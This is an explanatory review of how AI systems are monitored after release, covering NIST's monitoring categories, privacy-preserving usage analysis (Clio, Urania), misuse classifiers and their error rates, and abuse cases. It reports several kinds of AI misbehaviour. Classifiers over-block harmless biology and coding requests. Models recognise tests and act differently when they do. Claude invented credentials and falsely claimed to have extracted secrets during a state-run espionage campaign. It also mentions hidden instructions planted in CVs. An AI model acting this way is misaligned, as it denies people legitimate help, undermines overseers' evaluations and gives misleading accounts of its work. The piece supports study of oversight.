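# Overseeing AI Systems After Release: User Interactions, Outputs, Actions and Impacts

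## What is overseen after release, and who can see it

Oversight of an AI system after release, usually called post-deployment monitoring in the technical literature, means observing a system that people already use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Developers, regulators, organisations that buy AI products and outside researchers all do it. Other industries began monitoring their products earlier. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows the effects of medicines across the population and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that software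 developers were converging on monitoring routines by 2008, while AI still lacks settled methods and agreed terms.

The meaning of "deployment" is unsettled. Often it refers to a stage in a product's life. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, uses it for the period after a system is installed or released, and finds that many articles treat this period as a last check. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses it for one of four targets that governance can act on, alongside the data that developers train and test on, computing hardware, and models and algorithms. It defines deployment as what happens when people put a system to use in the world, including users' interactions with the system and "the resulting outputs, actions, and impacts."

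An inspector can examine a dataset or a data centre before the system has any users. But deployment happens only while people use the system, and much of it happens inside organisations that had no part in building the model.

### Four objects in one hiring decision

A hypothetical example shows the difference between interactions, outputs, actions and impacts. A recruiter pastes sixty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates for an accounting job. The request and the CVs are the interaction, and the ranked list the chatbot returns is the output. An AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as email, then sends rejections to the other fifty people, and sending them is the action. One of the fifty would have received an offer if the recruiter had read every CV, and the loss of that offer is the impact.

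The interaction log, the stored record of what the user sent and what the system answered, covers the request and the ranking. Someone who read only that log would probably find nothing wrong, because it lists ten plausible accountants in a plausible order. If the model marks down applicants with certain names, the pattern appears only when someone compares many rankings or submits the same CV under different names. The rejections are recorded in the agent's activity log and on the employer's mail server. None of these records shows the impact, which depends on what would have happened if the recruiter had not used the chatbot. The recruiter might also have ranked the applicant eleventh, in which case the logs would look the same but nobody would have lost an offer because of the chatbot.

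Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that recruiters who trust GPT-4 to screen CVs might reject people because of their names. Stein and colleagues add that if a few systems screen CVs for many employers, the risk of discrimination becomes correlated across those employers, because an applicant marked down by a model at one firm may well be screened by the same model at the next.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

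A developer could look for this fault in advance by running matched CVs through the model. This is worth doing, but a test that submits each pile of CVs once samples only one of many possible rankings. AI models typically give varying outputs for the same input, and Rao and colleagues repeat an earlier NIST warning that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice.

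The developer of a general-purpose chatbot also does not know that somebody will use it to rank accountants, or that an agent will act on the ranking before a person has looked at it. Stein and Dunlop observe that connecting a system to a web browser or another tool can change its performance, and that nobody can foresee every consequence of two AI systems interacting.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how developers can narrow this problem by testing on real conversations. Staff take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. They count the faults in these replies, forecast how common each will be after release, and later compare the forecasts with the actual rates. Across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour,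 the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or a little under 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

That is a decent forecast for common faults, but the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling 100 million messages a day would produce 500 faults daily. The forecast also depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one. OpenAI could check the forecasts only by measuring again after release.

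Another difficulty is that many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Replaying real conversations as tests seems to remove most of the clues. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled traditional test sets as tests almost 100% of the time, real traffic 5.4% of the time and replayed traffic 5.1%.

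Whether models then behave differently is much less clear. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported only "modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's automated audit judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether those choices got better or worse.

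*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's agents in safety tests with the same agents facing comparable decisions in real use, and found that all six models did worse in the tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when watched. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. So a test can overstate a danger as well as understate it, and the size of the error is hard to know without observations from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs too often mentioned being in a test.

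### The supply chain and its records

Who could check the recruiter's case depends on which organisations stand between the model and the applicant. The developer builds and trains the model. The host runs it on its servers. The application provider builds the product people use. The deployer, here the employer, uses that product in its own work, and the recruiter is the user. The applicant belongs to a separate group, which Stein and Dunlop call "affected people" and place at the end of the chain.

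One company can fill several roles. Stein and colleagues point out that OpenAI is developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. The French company Mistral, by contrast, developed a model called Mistral Large that Microsoft hosts, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, allow a further arrangement in which the employer runs everything itself. Applied to the hiring case, their account of who receives usage data gives roughly this distribution:

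| Party | Developer's own chatbot | Another firm's product on a hosted model | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, CVs and rankings | The same traffic if it is also the host; otherwise only what others pass on | Nothing, unless someone reports back |
| Host | Same company as the developer | Requests and answers that pass through its servers, often with an expectation of confidentiality | The employer itself, with whatever logs it keeps |
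| Application provider | Same company as the developer | Its customers' interaction logs | Often the employer itself |
| Deployer and user | The recruiter's own chats; the hiring decision | The recruiter's own chats; the hiring decision | Any logs it keeps; the hiring decision |

The companies that see thousands of applicant rankings do not see who got the job, and a rejected applicant sees only the rejection email. The employer knows whom it hired but sees only its own rankings. It may not see even those if staff use personal accounts. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that staff take work questions to AI services this way.

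Passing records along the supply chain would help, but the parties have reasons not to. Application providers and their users expect privacy from the host, although Stein and colleagues note that hosts may still process usage data anonymously for safety or commercial purposes. Rao and colleagues add that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Cen (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, also calls the supply relationships between these organisations sparsely documented and has published a dataset to start documenting them.

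Outsiders see even less. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, concede that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. They tried a public substitute, conversations that volunteers donated in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use were off by a factor of about three on average. For the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Donated chats might therefore help an outside researcher study the ranking, but they would be a poor guide to the agent that sent the rejections.

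Open-weight models are the hardest to oversee, though how hard depends on where they run. If the employer rents cloud servers, the host still receives and processes the traffic, but if it downloads the model onto its own machines, no request leaves the building. Stein and colleagues expect such hosts to be small and scattered, which makes it difficult even for a government to collect usage data at scale. The developer also cannot take the model back. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Outsiders can still observe only what gets outside the employer's organization: the agent's emails, any generated text that becomes public, and the applicant's complaint.

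Companies' internal use of their own models is also hard to see from outside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that deployments are most visible when a company offers a system to external users.

### NIST's six categories of monitoring

The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 under the number NIST AI 800-4, sorts the things that an organisation might monitor into six categories:

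- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? An update that makes the chatbot rank the same CVs differently would come up here.
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: are its outputs good, and is it transparent to the people who use it? Whether the recruiter ever reads past tenth place is a question of this kind.
- Security: where is it open to attack and misuse, for instance by an applicant who hides instructions to the chatbot in a CV?
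- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines, including those on discrimination?
- Large-scale impacts: does it "promote human flourishing"?

Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted the categories in April 2025 from 23 papers, with some help from three language models, which classified the abstracts. They then held three online workshops, for 33 federal experts, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives totals of about 200 external experts and more than 250 participants, but the three workshop figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or which methods work.

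The sixth category, "large-scale impacts", covers only properties of the AI system that have wide effects, because Rao and colleagues limit their scope to the system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators and broader economic trends. On a strict reading, this excludes the share of qualified applicants who lose offers. Participants were still asking "how to define impact?"

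The report names three neglected areas that cause difficulties whatever an organisation monitors. One is the lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," a participant said. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) had already observed that monitoring is relatively easy once somebody has chosen a metric. The hard part is deciding which data to keep so that an auditor can later check fairness for a group that nobody had in mind at the start. For example, an employer that stored the rankings but deleted the CVs could not investigate a complaint from older women with foreign degrees.

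The second gap is information sharing. Legal reporting duties aside, Rao and colleagues found that no central body receives reports of AI flaws and that each incident database applies its own criteria. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security hole. The third gap is poor visibility into the model, including its training data and reasoning. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

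The report lists known obstacles separately, as barriers. Vendors add features faster than their customers can review them, monitoring requires money and scarce expertise, and companies have little incentive to disclose what might embarrass them. Privacy is a different kind of barrier because better monitoring can itself do harm. Finding out whether names affect the rankings requires analysing the CVs of people who never chose to use the chatbot. Rao and colleagues call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off," a phrase they borrow from the designers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude.

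## Studying how systems are used without reading individual conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people do with Claude without having employees read their chats. Users send millions of messages a day, too many for people to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give other reasons in *Clio*: users type in sensitive personal and business information, reviewers may come across distressing material, and companies worry that usage figures will help competitors. In their pipeline, language models read the conversations, and analysts see only short descriptions of large groups of conversations.

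### How Clio works

A run starts with a random sample of conversations. Suppose the recruiter from the hiring example used a personal Claude account, and the sample includes the request to rank sixty CVs.

1. Clio extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. Ordinary code counts simple ones such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) answers a question such as what the user's overall request was. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. The recruiter's chat might become "the user asked for a ranking of applicants for an accounting job."
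2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups. It picks k provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated abuse could go unnoticed.
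4. A larger model names and describes each group. It receives 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside, so that the description picks out what is distinctive. Its instructions again rule out private details.
5. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If only one firm ranked accountants this way, the group would disappear here.
6. Another model reads the descriptions and removes those that still contain private information.
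7. Claude arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each group to a category, renames the category to fit its contents, and repeats this one level up.

Analysts can then browse the result as a tree or a map. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49. Anthropic's safety staff use a version that omits steps 5 and 6, and they can trace its results back to accounts.

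Clio could show that many people use Claude to rank job applicants, but not whether applicants' names affect the rankings, because its first step removes the names.

### Accuracy and privacy tests

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped these conversations, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84% across 18 topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude being evasive about such subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

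The 94% figure is somewhat generous because Clio received the list of correct topics in advance. When it created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues." Conversations written by Claude may also be tidier than real ones. The team therefore checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

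In a separate check of the groups, about 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there. Errors of this size hardly matter for a use that makes up a tenth of all traffic, but if a use makes up only a thousandth, the misplaced conversations could outnumber the ones that belong.

The privacy audit used a model to score text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (no identifying details). A score of 2 meant the text could identify a specific small group or organisation. The model scored a sample of 5,000 conversations (a table in the same paper gives 25,000) at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. No group description scored below 4.

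This is encouraging, but the auditor was a prompted language model. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The private examples in that test were group descriptions with fictional personal details added. The auditor might miss the same kinds of detail as the model that writes the descriptions, and the audit would not reveal those leaks. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures might be correlated across stages in this way.

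### Leaks from group descriptions

Clio's heuristic privacy protections seem to work well in practice, but they have no mathematical guarantee limiting how much private information they might let through. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *URANIA* that the protections depend on a model following instructions such as "do not include any proper nouns", and that a future model may follow these instructions less well.

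*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured what can leak from a cruder pipeline of the same general kind. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted "canaries", unique strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in them at a rate of 60%. The pipeline grouped the conversations with k-means and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 54 groups, 52 contained canaries, and the descriptions of 50 of those repeated at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, just under 3%, so the risk to any one person was low even though almost every description exposed somebody.

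Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching to blank out email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. None of the remaining 32 descriptions leaked a canary. This is weaker evidence of privacy because the blanking rules included patterns for canary-like strings, and they would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup." Mehta also did not test the two defences separately, so it is unclear whether withholding 22 groups was necessary.

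Clio does not quote conversations, and the 96% leak rate is not an estimate of how often Clio leaks information. But *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) cites a more direct challenge, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which showed that an attacker could extract sensitive information about a targeted user despite Clio's layers of protection.

### Differential privacy

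Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit in place of trust in a model's obedience. Let D be a dataset of conversations, and let D' be the same dataset with one conversation added or removed. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published report, with some randomness built in. S is any set of possible reports, for example all those that mention a certain rare illness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

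Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D') ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any kind of report by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A reader therefore learns little about whether a particular conversation was in the data. The multiplier is about 1.04 at ε = 0.04, an increase of roughly 4%. It is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 148 at ε = 5.

For example, suppose that 200 conversations concern bankruptcy if yours is included and 199 if it is not. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number, positive or negative, whose probability shrinks by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. To publish 203, it must draw 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Drawing 3 is exactly e^ε times as likely as drawing 4, which is the largest ratio the definition allows when δ is zero. A smaller ε makes large random numbers more common and the count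 less accurate.

Two further properties make the definition practical. If a company publishes several results from the same data, their ε values add up, so the company can set a total ε and divide it among the results. The guarantee also holds whatever anyone later does with a published result, including feeding it to a language model.

### How Urania applies it, and what it loses

Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, starts much as Clio does, with summaries and vectors. It then groups the conversations using a version of k-means that adds noise when computing each group's centre. It also adds noise to the count of conversations in each group and skips groups whose noisy count is too low. Urania samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania tallies the keywords, adds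 noise to the tallies and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the group's description from those keywords alone, so it cannot expose a conversation even if it follows its instructions badly.

The price is detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio, checking how many of the copy's topics Urania also found:

| Setting | ε for grouping | ε for keyword tallies | Topics found | Groups |
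|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | 91% | Not given |
| Loosest | 10 | 5 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Strictest | 2 | 1 | 8% | About 300 |

The group sizes and the keyword list each add 1, bringing the totals to 17 and 5, which correspond to multipliers of about 24 million and 148. Real leakage may be far smaller than these worst cases, but a guarantee that allows a factor of 24 million offers almost no protection. In this experiment, Urania could either find most of the topics or offer a meaningful formal limit on leakage, but not both.

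Liu and colleagues give an example of the information Urania can lose. A user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. When language models compared the two systems' summaries, they chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time, but when they scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

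A direct test for leaks was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues tried to tell from the summaries whether one sensitive medical conversation had been among about 100 others. The AUROC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the Clio copy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance.

Google has since used Urania with a far tighter privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot, in the first quarter of 2026. The total ε was at most 0.04, with δ at zero, and the study still produced about 830 groups. Random sampling helped make this possible, because nobody can be sure that a given conversation was in the sample. Noise still prevented some analyses, including precise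 comparisons of how wordy people's requests were in different categories.

### One person with 100 conversations

The guarantee in both Google studies covers a single conversation, but most people who worry about privacy want protection for everything they have typed. Suppose someone edits photographs of a visible skin condition in 100 conversations, all in the pool from which Google draws its sample. If none of those conversations were in the pool, there would be a 1% chance that the published report would mention the condition.

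Adding one conversation can multiply that chance by at most e^0.04, raising it from 1% to 1.04%. A second can multiply it by e^0.04 again. After 100 conversations the maximum multiplier is e^(100 × 0.04) = e^4, or about 55, so the chance could be as high as 55%. The actual increase would probably be much smaller, since few of the 100 conversations would end up in the sample. But the guarantee no longer rules out a report that depends heavily on this one person. With a looser budget, it stops ruling this out almost immediately. At ε = 5, a second conversation raises the maximum multiplier from 148 to about 22,000.

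Liu and colleagues left open the problem of protecting all of a user's conversations together. Razeghi adds up each person's contributions and scales them down to a fixed maximum before adding noise, so someone with 100 conversations has no more influence than the maximum allows. The results therefore understate what heavy users do. Analysts must also fix the list of topics in advance, without looking at the data they want to protect, so they cannot discover unexpected uses. Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which are very different from chatbot conversations.

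Clio has no formal guarantee, but it does better here in one respect. Its minimum group size applies to separate accounts as well as conversations, so one prolific user cannot create a group alone.

### What large studies have found

The first big Clio study covered a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 17 to 24 October 2024. Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of these conversations. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6 to 10%.

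Anthropic has followed this with a series of reports called the Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day during the spring, whereas earlier editions had covered a single week. A classifier labelled the main output of each conversation in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

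Some patterns over time give a reason to trust the labels, because a classifier that had badly mislabeled the conversations would be unlikely to produce them. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. Requests for recipes peaked around 6 p.m.

Comparing editions is harder. Anthropic's *Economic Index* put coding at 36% of its total sample in September 2025 and reported a figure of one-sixth in June 2026. The difference probably does not reflect a collapse in coding, because the June figure counts outputs instead of tasks and leaves out Claude Code, the company's programming product. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had already described coding work moving from Claude.ai to its API, the service through which other software calls the model. That edition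 used a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to the trade site PPC Land. It also found that use was becoming less concentrated, with the ten most common tasks making up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% in November.

Google's larger equivalent, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), analysed nearly 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode, a conversational form of Google search. PPC Land reports that the sample ran from 6 to 19 April 2026. Strand told Axios (2026) that Gemini use touched 70% of occupations but was "very shallow", covering only 21% of the average worker's tasks. Fewer than 10% of interactions seemed to be attempts to automate non-routine mental work. Axios describes these results as broadly similar to earlier research from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic had found more automation.

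The image study by Tucker-Ray and colleagues covers a narrower activity. In nearly 80% of the conversations that followed social media trends, users asked for pictures with people in them. Jokes and meme formats were among the rarest requests.

### Users and uses that the studies miss

Each company sees only its own users, and users differ from one company to another. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections of chats with other models and found many requests to write prompts for an image generator in one, and many attempts to test a model's limits in the other. If someone writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about a rash, Anthropic's data would include only the coding and OpenAI's only the medical question, so neither company could tell from its own data that the same person did both.

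Business use is the larger gap. The 2024 Clio study left out Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans and all API customers. Anthropic's later reports do include its own API, which mostly captures businesses, according to Anthropic (2026). Google's *Understanding the AI economy* leaves out a good deal, including Google Workspace, Google's enterprise platforms and agentic coding. If the recruiter had used an employer's Enterprise plan, the CVs would not have entered the 2024 Clio sample. Companies probably use products like these to make many of their decisions about other people, such as whom to hire or insure.

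A classifier can also misjudge what users meant, because it has only the text, and the same text can serve different purposes. Anthropic's June report labels 42% of translation conversations as work and 44% as personal, but a request to translate a letter may contain no clue about which it is. Tamkin and colleagues warn that people can misrepresent their purpose, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests to several models.

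Even a user's job is hard to infer from usage data. Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to samples of the respondents' sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, apparently because managers use Claude for other things. The survey can also cover what happened at work, which usage data leave out, but its respondents are far from typical. About 30% work in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

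These methods leave out rare events by design. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations and discards small groups, and differential privacy hides the influence of any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

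## Detecting misuse in conversations and acting against accounts

To find one dangerous user, a company has to check every conversation and be able to trace a suspicious one to an account. Clio's privacy protections prevent both. The company also has to work quickly to stop a harmful answer before the user reads it. Large providers check conversations in stages, running automatic checks that need little compute on all traffic and keeping slower checks that need more compute for the small part that looks suspicious.

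### From the first check to a ban

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how botulism paralyses muscles. While the chatbot responds, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as permitted and prohibited, checks the exchange. This first check can be crude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's system, quotes OpenAI's description of its first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that checks only whether the content relates to biology. The student's question is about biology, so it goes to a stronger classifier, which should recognise ordinary coursework and let the answer through. If it doesn't, the provider can block the answer or have a less capable model write one.

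*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also describes later checks. Slower classifiers re-examine flagged exchanges when nobody is waiting for a reply, and periodic log reviews can reveal patterns that the instant checks miss. Staff then separate real cases from false alarms and judge how serious each one is. The company may warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. Occasionally it must also decide whether to tell the police, as OpenAI had to about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

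Automated checks miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered production incidents in general, so the share for misuse could be quite different.

It is hard to tell from public documents how thoroughly each company does all this. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that seven explicitly mentioned monitoring users and six monitoring outputs. Anthropic's framework was among the four that didn't mention monitoring users, although the company regularly bans accounts for misuse. The comparison therefore covers only what companies put in these documents, and they may do more.

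### Error rates and computing costs

The most precise published figures concern Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, which examined questions and answers separately, increased the computing needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. Anthropic then tried a classifier that examines both together, which more than halved the number of successful attacks in tests but needed 50% more computing.

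The current version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while generating text. The probe checks all traffic and requires almost no extra computation. When it flags an exchange, a stronger classifier also examines it, and the system combines the two results. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to another check rather than a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier that examines whole exchanges. The system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. During a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

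Newer models have more sensitive classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5. A classifier that Anthropic added later in June also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

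Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 would probably now answer the nursing student, but it would not answer a professional virologist. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

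These figures are relative and do not give a false-flag rate for the newest models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. The remaining sessions include both correct and mistaken flags. One session can contain many queries, so these session figures are not comparable with the 0.05%.

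The share of dangerous requests that a classifier catches is harder to measure than the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a company can estimate false flags by counting refusals. But nobody knows how many dangerous conversations passed unnoticed, so developers have to rely on staged attacks. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is a good result, but it applies to real attacks only if the testers were as inventive as real attackers.

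### Why most flags are wrong

When dangerous conversations are rare, even a classifier with a low false-flag rate can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If 1,000 of a provider's 1 billion conversations are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 950 dangerous conversations and 999,999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is just under 0.1%, so a user whose conversation it flags is almost certainly innocent.

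In general, if p is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags,

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Raising s barely improves precision. A classifier that caught all 1,000 dangerous conversations would still have a precision of about 0.1%. Lowering f helps more, but to reach 50% precision, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million. Precision also depends heavily on how common the misuse is. If one conversation in a thousand involved fraud, a classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 49%.

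Staff could not carefully read a million flagged conversations. At an assumed five minutes each, this would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full time for a year. Suppose a second automatic check keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. About 1,855 conversations remain, of which 855 are dangerous, so precision rises to about 46%. Staff could read them in about 155 hours. The second check also discards 95 dangerous conversations, bringing the total missed to 145.

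This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes: a harmless conversation that fooled the first is no more likely than any other to fool the second. In practice it probably is more likely. The first check's false flags will include a lot of toxicology homework and crime fiction, which a second classifier would also find difficult, especially if the same company trained it on similar examples. The table shows how much this matters, using the same assumed figures:

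| Checks | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 950 | 999,999 | 0.09% |
| Second check, independent mistakes | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |
| Second check repeats a fifth of the first's false flags | 855 | About 200,000 | 0.4% |
| Second check repeats all of them | 855 | 999,999 | 0.09% |

Anthropic found that its probe and external classifier each catch things the other misses. This suggests that their mistakes overlap only partly, but it is far from showing that the mistakes are independent. The same ambiguous text can also mislead a human reviewer. Information from outside the text would probably help more than another reading, such as whether the account belongs to a nursing school or whether forty new accounts sent nearly the same request that morning.

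The precision a company needs depends on what it does after a conversation is flagged. Switching to a weaker model by mistake gives a student a slightly worse answer, while a mistaken ban could shut down a business that depends on the model. A precision of 46% is high enough to justify asking someone to read the conversation, but far too low for automatic bans.

### An espionage campaign on Claude

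Investigators can detect some misuse only by connecting many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case, in which the company detected suspicious activity in Claude Code in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November.

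The attackers had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than human hackers could work. Many of the tasks looked innocent, so someone who read one exchange at a time might have found nothing wrong.

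Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its investigation took ten days, but its public summary does not give a start date for the campaign, so the attackers may have gone unnoticed for much longer. The records were also an unreliable guide to the damage, because Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have extracted secret information that was public. Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude, but not anything it did with other tools.

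### Influence campaigns on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The company had banned the accounts behind both. The Russian group ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was the employees' own research.

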